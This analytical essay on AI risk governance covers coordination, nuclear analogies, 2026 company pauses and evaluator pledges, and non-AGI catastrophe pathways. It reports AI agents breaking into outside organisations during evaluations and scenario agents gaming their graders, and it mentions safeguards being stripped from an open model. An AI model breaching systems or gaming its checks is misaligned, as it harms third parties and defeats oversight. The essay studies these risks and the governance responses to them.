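A common objection to defensive acceleration is that many defensive tools are also useful for attack. A model that finds software flaws for developers to fix could find the same flaws for criminals. Defenders have an advantage in that a single patch can protect everyone who installs it, but they must protect every important system, while an attacker may need only one that they missed.

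The objection is strongest against tools that find flaws and much weaker against other defenses. An air filter does little for someone spreading a virus, and a bank's tested backup doesn't help a thief. Buterin advises favoring tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. When a tool is useful for both, giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing was meant to do, can help, but only if they use the time to fix what they find.

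### Patches that some institutions cannot install

Even a perfect patch protects only the institutions able to install it. In the example of the 1,000 banks, many of the 210 still exposed after seven months would probably be small banks with few technical staff, or banks with old systems that people are afraid to change. The calculation may overestimate how quickly these banks install the patch, because it assumes that a bank that has already waited six months is as likely to install it in the next 60 days as any other. Milan Gandhi and colleagues include patch adoption rates among their measures of how well a country could cope with an attack.

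The NCSC recommends taking old systems offline when nobody can patch them. A bank may be able to do this with a forgotten server but not with the system that pays wages. Buterin's proposal to hold owners liable would give the bank a stronger reason to replace that system, but would not by itself provide the money or staff to do so.

Another answer is for organisations to leave their security to a specialist. AISI notes that most already rely on cloud services and outside companies for much of it, and such a provider can update thousands of customers at once. The number of exposed banks might then fall from 595 to a handful, but the banks might all depend on one provider, as participants in RAND's workshop feared.

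## Coordination as an explanation of good outcomes

Coordination means restraint or joint action that each party undertakes because it expects others to do the same. From outside, it can look identical to parallel self-interest, in which parties behave alike because each gains from the behaviour whatever the others do. For example, if 1,000 banks all install the same patch in one week, they may not have coordinated, since each bank has its own reason to keep thieves out.

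Suppose two banks are deciding whether to delay large transfers by AI agents. If only one does, impatient customers worth $5 million a month move to the other. If a delay prevents $8 million a month in fraud at each bank, a bank that delays alone gains $3 million, so both banks will delay without any agreement. If it prevents only $3 million, a bank that delays alone loses $2 million a month, though each would gain $3 million if both delayed.

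In the second case the banks need an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. A bank that secretly drops the delay gains $5 million a month instead of $3 million, until its rival finds out and drops the delay too. After that, neither gains anything. If detection takes nine months, cheating earns the bank an extra $18 million and then costs it $9 million over the rest of the year. If detection takes one month, cheating earns it an extra $2 million and then costs it $33 million. The agreement is therefore much more likely to last if each bank can quickly see what the other is doing.

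### Forecasts of nuclear proliferation

Coordination is a common explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, counts only ten states that have ever built or acquired the weapons, although dozens could have. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine.

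Vermeer presents Kennedy's remark as a pessimistic prediction that did not come true. But Kennedy was answering a question about talks on a nuclear test ban, and he said this might happen "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, so his condition was at least partly met. He was also arguing for a treaty, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

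Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes another statement by Kennedy that there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the presidential term in 1964. In October of that year, China became only the fifth country to test a nuclear bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, did not open for signature until 1968, so it can't explain why this forecast was wrong. Kennedy may have exaggerated, or other obstacles may already have been slowing the spread. He may also have meant countries able to build a bomb, in which case the number of tests is the wrong comparison.

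Nuclear weapons spread more slowly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Six states acquired them in the 23 years before the treaty, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them. Four more have done so in the 58 years since, compared with about 15 if the earlier pace had continued. However, the great powers had the strongest reasons to want the bomb and the most resources to build it, so the pace would probably have fallen once they had it, even without the treaty.

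### Comparing countries

Besides the treaty, the possible explanations are security guarantees from an ally, the cost of a weapons programme, lack of interest, and luck.

The record of the treaty's members is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it looks. None of the four later nuclear states tested a weapon as an acknowledged member. India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined after giving up its weapons, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal. But a government that wants a bomb has good reason not to join, so membership could correlate with restraint even if the treaty had no effect, just as the useless conference on AI payments correlated with success. Comparing pairs of countries that differ in one important way gives better evidence.

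| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and West Germany with Pakistan and North Korea | The two rich countries did not build a bomb; the two poorer ones did | Cost alone does not decide | The rich countries had American protection |
| West Germany with Britain and France | All belonged to NATO, but only Britain and France built a bomb | A guarantee is not always enough | West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons |
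| Sweden with West Germany | Sweden had no formal guarantee but gave up its weapons research in the 1960s | A formal guarantee is not always necessary | Sweden may have expected Western help in a war |
| South Korea before and after the mid-1970s | It began a weapons effort as American troops left and stopped under American pressure | An ally can influence the decision | It ratified the NPT at about the same time |
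| Argentina and Brazil with India and Pakistan | The first pair agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants; the second pair both tested weapons in 1998 | Rivals can restrain each other | India also feared China, and military rule had ended in Argentina and Brazil |

An analyst who wants to separate the treaty's effect from a lack of interest in weapons should concentrate on countries that had started a weapons effort or seriously considered one. Canada helped with the wartime research that led to the bomb and never built its own, so we learn little from its membership. The treaty could have made more difference to a country that could build a bomb, feared a neighbour and would go without one only if the neighbour did too. Inspections would help such a country just as quick detection helps the two banks.

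Argentina and Brazil fit this description best. Neither had joined the NPT by 1991, so membership cannot explain their agreement. Coordination between them could, but their new civilian governments may have wanted to end their nuclear programmes anyway, as an expensive legacy of military rule. Records of what each government planned to do if the other refused inspections would help settle whether coordination made the difference.

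Some countries probably had more than one sufficient reason not to build nuclear weapons. Japan had American protection, strong public opposition to nuclear weapons and treaty obligations, and any one of these might have been enough. Luck also played a role. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite being a member of the NPT, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 Gulf War. Without that invasion, there might now be more nuclear states.

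Some countries would therefore have gone without nuclear weapons even without the NPT, while others may have held back because of it. The small number of nuclear-armed countries does not show how many belong in each group. Cooperation can also do harm. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated proliferation, although it also produced important parts of today's controls.

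### The pauses of summer 2026

AI companies showed restraint in 2026 both before and after they made promises to one another. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

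Afterwards, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

These pledges came after the summer pauses, so they can't explain them. Each company's self-interest is enough to explain why it paused. A company whose agents have just attacked someone has reason to stop and repair its controls, whatever its rivals do, if only to avoid lawsuits. Each company may have found it easier to pause because the other was in trouble too, but showing this would require internal records or evidence that one company shortened its pause when its rival resumed training.

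The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September, after more incidents involving its agents. Although this pause came after the pledges, it was not necessarily a result of them. The pledges concerned evaluators, and OpenAI again had its own reason to stop.

### What the evaluator pledges changed

The pledges were vague about what access evaluators would have. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed a standard in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to embed several evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

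Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Another evaluator, SecureBio, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so its arrangement falls short of the forum's standard on editorial control.

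OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the work and considers all four assessors good choices.

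Both companies had worked with outside evaluators before September, so the pledges can at most explain why evaluators got more access. Coordination is a poor explanation of Anthropic's promise, which came first and was not conditional on a rival's. Coordination better explains Altman's promise, which he made in response. If Amodei had said nothing, Altman would probably not have promised employee-level access that day.

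OpenAI's reasons for bringing in assessors in November are harder to establish. Its announcement said that the assessments supported its commitments under a White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats the announcement as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, whereas Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. The announcement shows only that the accord was one of OpenAI's stated reasons.

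ITPro also mentions the summer's incidents and a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI at about the same time. The lawsuit probably didn't start the programme. Reuters had reported by mid-October, in the story CNA carried, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so the talks were under way about a month before the announcement. The incidents, the pledges and the accord all came early enough to be causes.

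### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord became easier to test on 3 December, when officials and the companies set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. Each is also to announce, by the same date, a process for keeping models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

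Meeting the deadlines would show that the companies complied with the accord, but they might have done the same things without it. To show that the accord changed their behaviour, an analyst would need to know what each company was already doing on 28 September and what it planned to do next. If Meta had no external auditor and no plan to hire one, then hired one in December, that would be much better evidence of the accord's effect than OpenAI renaming an assessment it had already arranged.

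If most developers that did not sign also hire auditors by January, lawsuits or customers may be the cause. This comparison is imperfect because the companies that signed may be the ones that already intended to improve.

A company's actions are most informative when they require it to give something up and it had previously resisted them. According to CNA, Anthropic had sought significant control over publication but became more open in its talks with evaluators shortly before it announced METR's access. This suggests that something changed its position. It could have been the September pledge, the forum's letter, METR's bargaining or the publicity that Reuters had just given the dispute. Dated drafts of the contract might show which of these it was.

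None of this would establish coordination unless each company's behaviour also depended on what the others did. The clearest test would come if one signatory openly abandoned its auditor. If the others kept theirs, they probably had their own reasons or feared the government. If they soon dropped theirs too, the earlier restraint had probably depended on everyone taking part.

### The channel between the United States and China

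In late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. That article and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) both report that the dialogue was to meet by November.

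Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims, which include sharing ways to test advanced models and establishing a direct channel for serious incidents. The channel agreed in September was therefore probably not yet working. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders met for an hour amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips.

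The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

Self-interest may not be enough to keep humans involved in military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An army that waits for human approval may be at a disadvantage if its opponent does not, so each side has reason to want assurance that the other will wait too. But neither can easily check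 whether an officer on the other side considered a recommendation before approving it.

The incident channel would be easier to judge. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company by accident. If Washington warns Beijing within an hour and Beijing cancels a planned retaliation, the channel has probably mattered. We would need records showing that Beijing believed the warning and would not have learned of the accident in time from the company or the press. Until the governments use the channel, we can learn very little about its value from a peaceful year.

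### How far the nuclear comparison applies

A common objection is that the nuclear example is misleading because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains that efforts to stop proliferation have focused on things people can monitor and control, such as fissionable material, weapons tests and missiles. AI development produces model weights, code and user interfaces, which people can copy. He adds that American export controls failed to prevent the spread of encryption software, and he advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

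Secrecy had failed for nuclear knowledge too. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing findings on fission, and some journals began to hold back papers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow to take the matter seriously.

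One reply is that AI does have a physical bottleneck. Training the strongest models requires large numbers of specialised chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips and check how their owners use them. Vermeer thinks international governance like that for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, needs substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that people can monitor and control. He writes that the nuclear model will be less applicable if no such assets exist.

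The reply is strongest for a new training run at the frontier. If inspections revealed a secret run within one month instead of nine, a country would have less to gain from breaking an agreement, as in the example of the two banks. Inspectors would need to know what calculations the chips had performed as well as how many there were, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or run a shop's customer service chatbot.

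The reply is much weaker once a model has spread, because inspecting data centers cannot recall it. Open models are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, so chip monitoring could delay access to a dangerous capability, but perhaps not for long.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways unrelated to chips. Vermeer notes that governments led the control of nuclear weapons, while commercial uses have driven AI development. There was also a detailed and widely accepted account of how nuclear war would be catastrophic, and he thinks descriptions of catastrophe from AI have been less rigorous. Parties that disagree about the danger will find it harder to agree on how much restraint is justified.

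For AI that poses great risks but is easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules. He reports that researchers widely observed the pause, which he attributes to their small number and shared view of the risks. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* gives the scientists less credit, because federal guidelines and local laws followed, and argues that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient. Not all later scientists showed the same restraint. In 2018, a Chinese researcher announced the first babies with edited genomes, whose creation had broken his country's rules.

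The leading AI companies are also few, but they compete for far more money than those biologists did and disagree more about the danger. The biologists understood that their pause was temporary, and official guidelines in 1976 gave them a way to resume. AI companies may likewise find a pledge to pause easier to keep if it specifies the conditions for resuming.

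## Whether backward reasoning finds non-AGI pathways that threat models miss

People set up the pledges, patches and circuit breakers described so far, but nobody designed some of the other protections. For example, depositors are slow to move their money, and fakes were already so cheap to make that AI added little. An analyst who finds such a protection by asking why things went well can then ask what would happen if AI eroded it. This might reveal dangers that lists of hazards leave out, including some that don't require AGI.

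The argument for this has four premises:

1. Good outcomes depend on background processes that threat models hold fixed.
2. Asking why things went well exposes those processes.
3. Losing such a process opens a route to catastrophe.
4. Some of these losses require no AGI.

If all four are true, reasoning backward leads to non-AGI pathways. Showing that threat models miss those pathways also requires checking what analysts who reason forward have already written.

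### What threat models hold fixed

Every threat model holds something fixed, because nobody can vary everything at once. To build a set of scenarios about advanced AI, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, worked forward from nine conditions, such as whether AI can make AI research three times faster and whether developers publish the weights of very powerful models. Treating each condition as true or false gives 512 combinations (2⁹). CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

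The team left public backlash out of the nine conditions because it saw backlash as a cause of other conditions, and left out job loss because it saw job loss as a consequence of them. Both could still appear in a story, but the team did not vary them separately.

A threat modeler could object that leaving a factor off a list doesn't mean assuming it will never change, and that some forward analysts study the background directly. Bengio and colleagues have chapters on labor markets, human autonomy and societal resilience, and their writing group included Kasirzadeh, whose work is about how resilience erodes. So it is wrong to say that threat modelers in general ignore the background. But each model still holds some protections fixed, and an analyst who looks only at the model may not see which of them matter.

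The second premise is that asking about success reveals those protections. CFG is a good place to try this because it omits the scenario where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more important for policy. An analyst reasoning backward would start with such a world and ask what kept it safe. Perhaps defenders patched quickly, or criminals found it hard to build an organisation around a model, or hardly anyone with the necessary skill wanted to cause mass harm. If the last of these was the main protection, a model that required less skill from its users would be more dangerous than its test scores suggested.

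There are good reasons to distrust the answers people give. In the experiments on imagined success, participants gave relatively more credit to their own skill and effort, and the RAND workshop's conclusions closely matched the history lessons its organisers had supplied. But the question only has to produce candidates, since the analyst can test them afterwards.

The best example of the second premise is in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which most readers would class as a threat model. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well so far because all three have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need human minds to spread, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They add that this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

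This is backward reasoning from an observed outcome, and it identifies a protection that nobody designed and no agency maintains. The researchers may not have found the idea that way, since people often write an argument in a different order than they thought of it.

### From a lost safeguard to a catastrophe

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because losing a safeguard does harm only when there is also a hazard. For example, a bank that dismisses the night-shift clerk who can halt transfers loses no money on nights when nobody attacks it. Many harms also never become catastrophes, and prices recovered even after the flash crash of 2010.

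We can express the objection as a product of three numbers. Suppose the payment system has a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, safeguards let 10% of such attacks through, and 2% of those cause irreversible, society-wide harm. The annual chance of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. Without the safeguards, it rises to 1 in 1,000. But if nobody attacks, or if people can always recover, the chance is zero with or without safeguards. A full account of a pathway therefore has to identify what was lost, name a hazard, and explain why people could not recover.

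Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, recovery might fail because many smaller harms have already weakened a society before a single event triggers its collapse. If this weakening raised the share of successful attacks that end in catastrophe from 2% to 40%, the annual chance of catastrophe without safeguards would be 2% (0.05 × 0.40).

She illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost every activity. The first two columns of the table summarise the scenario's five threats, and the third gives an inference about what each threat has eroded.

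| Threat | What has happened by 2040 | Protection that may have been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI tailors propaganda to each person and adjusts it as the person responds | Personal persuasion on a mass scale cost too much |
| Insecurity | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design deadlier pathogens, and fakes imitate people's trusted contacts | Serious attacks took rare skill, and people could recognise those they knew |
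| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies and authoritarian states both watch almost everyone, so people change how they behave | Watching everyone took too many staff |
| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy | Employers needed workers, and countries needed one another's trade |
| Rights infringement | Constant data collection ends privacy, discourages dissent and leads to discriminatory profiling | Officials lacked the data to profile everyone |

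The collapse begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts cut off services to billions of people and bring down financial markets already destabilised by manipulation. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have deepened divisions that hinder attempts to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

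The scenario includes the hazard that the third premise needs, but it doesn't show that the collapse depends on accumulated erosion. According to the hypothesis, a fairly small disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society. But the attack in the story blacks out three continents, which might devastate a healthy society too. A better illustration would compare two societies that suffer the same modest attack, one eroded and one not, and explain why only the eroded one fails to recover.

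Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the world is now far more interconnected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that such a shock would be irreversible, because most economies recovered.

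Another objection is that so many interacting disruptions would be impossible to track. She thinks this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with bodies that watch particular sectors and share warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She also recommends testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. Until somebody runs them, a figure like the 40% above has little basis.

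Most of this story requires no AGI, since the blackouts need only skill at hacking, and the surveillance needs only cameras and programs that recognise people. It is less clear whether the economic threat requires AGI. New jobs fail to appear partly because AI systems handle their own maintenance and even creative development, which some people would call AGI. But the blackouts could still happen if far fewer people had lost their jobs.

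### Which losses need AGI

Someone could accept the first three premises and still doubt the fourth, because people may be able to repair the losses that need no AGI, and permanent losses may require AI that can replace people almost everywhere. The mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe are a good test of this doubt, because their central claim is that people could permanently lose influence without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by AI systems.

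The economic mechanism begins with competition. A company that carefully supervises its AI loses business to one that doesn't, and investors prefer AI workers, which companies can copy. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate. Labor has long received about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. As wages disappear, people lose influence over what the economy produces. In the milder version, they stay rich through investments or state support but have less and less say in economic decisions. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to buy necessities.

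Culture could drift in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems create, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology no longer needs healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small real example from 2023, when users of Microsoft's Bing Chat posted conversations with an erratic and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Those posts entered the training data of later models, and even those from other companies can easily fall into the same behaviour.

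States could lose their reasons to listen to citizens. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might too. A government with automated forces would not have to persuade soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could also help the police predict and prevent protests, and it could make laws too complicated for anyone to understand without help.

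These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them just as they lose their power as taxpayers.

The early steps don't require AGI. Students may avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, even if it never does. Companies already lobby against regulation, and the governments of oil states can depend little on taxpayers without any AI. Sydney appeared in a model that was not AGI.

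The later steps do require AI that outperforms people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish AI from earlier machines by its potential to compete with or outperform people in nearly all cognitive work. Without that ability, people who lost one kind of job could take another, and labor's share of income would probably not fall toward zero. A government would still need human officials, engineers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. People would lose power gradually, but the loss would become permanent only with something like AGI.

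This supports the objection to the fourth premise, but only for slow displacement. Mass death is irreversible too, and long winter blackouts could cause it by stopping heating, water and medical care across several countries. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for sudden failures of services that people can't live without, if ordinary ways of coping have already disappeared.

### A future in which AI stays narrow

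CFG's *The future of AI* includes a scenario called Plateau, in which AI remains useful but never reaches general intelligence. Developers run out of high-quality training data, and agents learn to trick the programs that grade their work instead of mastering the task. Investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. By late 2026, progress has levelled off, and developers focus on smaller models that run on phones and laptops.

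AI development in 2026 differed from Plateau, at least in hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed rapid gains. Plateau is therefore more useful now for asking what weaker AI could do than for predicting how AI will develop.

The scenario has two endings, which depend on whether a leading company's last huge training run succeeds. In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks plunge and many start-ups close, but people keep using the tools they have, and slower change gives them time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large firms and essential services have strong defenses. Nobody creates a new biological weapon with AI, partly because the models aren't good enough and partly because suppliers have become more secure.

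In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run produces a much more reliable agent. Four months later another company releases an open-weight model nearly as good, with safeguards meant to resist tampering. Researchers remove the safeguards in December 2027, and uncensored copies spread online. Hackers use them to overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments. Disinformation spreads, protesters fill major capitals, and great powers ignore attacks on their rivals. Attackers take over thousands of American servers, and the shutdown that contains the breach causes billions of dollars in damage.

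The scenario ends without a catastrophe. NATO and the European Union expand their cyber defense bodies, while the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of very large models. AI companies sell better defensive tools, and governments spend more on security. By mid-2029, people are constantly vigilant and have little trust.

This is a detailed non-AGI route to serious harm, and CFG built it by reasoning forward. It also illustrates the objection to the third premise, since a dangerous tool spreads, several protections fail and society still recovers. Adaptation, defensive technology and coordination all contribute to the recovery, but it isn't clear from the story which of them was necessary. An analyst could find out by reasoning backward from the ending, for instance by removing the new defensive tools and asking whether the attacks would then have reached hospitals or power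 stations.

### What the backward exercises added

Participants in the workshop that Lempert and colleagues organised at RAND raised concerns about the five processes in the table below. Forward analysts have covered all of them, at least in part. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart for displaced labor that runs from more capable AI to widespread use, then to the loss of paid work, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to survive.

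| Concern | Forward analysis that covers it | Full route to catastrophe? | AGI needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few providers | CFG warns that power may concentrate among AI developers, chip suppliers and owners of data centers | No | No |
| Lost public expertise | Partly covered by Kulveit and colleagues, who expect less investment in human skills and more reliance on AI advice in government | No, only a step in a longer route | No |
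| Investment collapse | CFG describes one in "A bright winter" | No, and the story ends well | No |
| Regulatory capture | Kulveit and colleagues describe companies using their wealth to influence governments | No, only a step in a longer route | No |
| Displaced labor | Bengio and colleagues have a chapter on labor markets, and Kulveit and colleagues trace the consequences | Yes | Not for large job losses, but probably for the full route |

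The workshop took place in June 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues or CFG had published their accounts, so the overlap doesn't show that threat modelers had these ideas first. But for an analyst choosing a method today, this evidence suggests that the workshop would add few concerns to those already in the literature.

The table also shows that none of the four concerns that need no AGI has a full route to catastrophe, and that the one concern with a full route probably needs AGI. Kasirzadeh's story provides a route that could work without AGI, but she assembled it from risks that researchers had already catalogued. Society's dependence on human participation is the strongest discovery that looks like backward reasoning, but the last steps of the route it leads to need AI that outperforms people.

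Someone could still build a complete non-AGI pathway from the workshop's concerns. Suppose one provider runs the AI agents for a country's payments, hospitals and food distribution, and public agencies have lost the staff who could do the work by hand. Investors then abandon the provider, which goes bankrupt and shuts down its servers within a week. Patients miss treatment, and shops can't order food.

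Dependence on a provider may be a route to catastrophe, but to show this, one would have to explain why the government couldn't take over the servers, why neighbouring countries couldn't send food, and why people would die on a massive scale before either happened.

### Resistance and correction

Backward reasoning might remove pathways from a threat model as well as add them. An analyst who asks why earlier technologies did not ruin society will find strikes, protests and new laws among the reasons. Including such responses in the model can make some pathways look less likely.

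Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both gradual scenarios for leaving such responses out. He says the feedback in them always makes the danger worse, and that people watch the decline without serious opposition. He considers this unlikely, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers AI threatens are also highly skilled, which may help them organise.

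Countries may respond differently too. Jedlička thinks that strong labor rights and social security may help the European Union absorb job losses, while China's government can tightly control both deployment and public debate. He therefore expects AI's effects to branch in several directions.

The two papers contradict part of his claim, because Kasirzadeh does not describe only harmful feedback. Her diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance. In a note on open questions, she also asks how to detect the point beyond which negative feedback, a response that counteracts a change, can no longer contain an escalating process.

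But these corrections hardly affect her story. When people resist surveillance, governments watch them even more closely. A basic income could have helped the unemployed, but companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. Nobody in the 2040 scenario wins a strike, repeals a surveillance law or repairs an institution in time to matter, so Jedlička's criticism is fair as a description of the plot.

This criticism is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They discuss boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution, and devote a section to the hope that states, markets and culture would keep one another in check. They also propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly temporary, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries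 that refused them could become more powerful. In recognising that countries may choose differently, they also partly answer the complaint about uniform change.

They argue that correction would fail even if people tried it. This argument is weak on timing. AI-equipped police could prevent a revolt, as they say, but people might revolt while governments still depended on human officers. A simplified model in the paper makes this harder to judge. In the model, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so workers might feel little need to resist until late. Whether resistance could succeed would then depend on how long governments still needed human police and soldiers after wages began to fall, which neither paper estimates.

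An example shows why it matters whether correction lasts. Suppose the number of unresolved faults in the payment system would grow by 20% a year if nobody repaired them. Staff repair 30% in the first year, but that share falls by three percentage points each year because banks keep cutting their jobs. After four years there are about 20% fewer faults than at the start, and an observer would conclude that correction was working. After ten years there are 36% more than at the start. Had staff kept repairing 30% a year, the number would have fallen by about 65%.

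Jedlička is right that a model without repairs would be misleading, since it would predict about six times as many faults after ten years. But, as Kasirzadeh argues, a society can recover for a while even as its ability to correct itself declines. An analyst would have to measure how that ability changes to decide which account fits a real case.

Jedlička acknowledges the risk of survivorship bias, or drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Societies have often escaped traps created by technology, but this doesn't guarantee that they will escape from AI more capable than people. He also accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, that failed revolts can strengthen those in power, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any uprising. He does not specify the conditions under which resistance succeeds. His history is therefore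 a reason to consider the gradual routes less likely, but not to rule them out.

Resistance could also create a new route. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect transformative AI, whether or not it arrives. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers ruin a healthy bank because they believe it will fail. Groups that depend on AI might fight groups that want to stop it, or governments might confront one another over who will build it first. Belief alone could start the conflict, so no step requires AGI. Jedlička doesn't trace this as far as a catastrophe, though a large war between nuclear powers could become one.

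### How to compare the two directions

It remains unclear whether reasoning backward finds more non-AGI pathways than reasoning forward. The RAND workshop had no comparison group, and the experiments on premortems and preparades had little to do with AI risk. A fair comparison would have to give everyone the same information.

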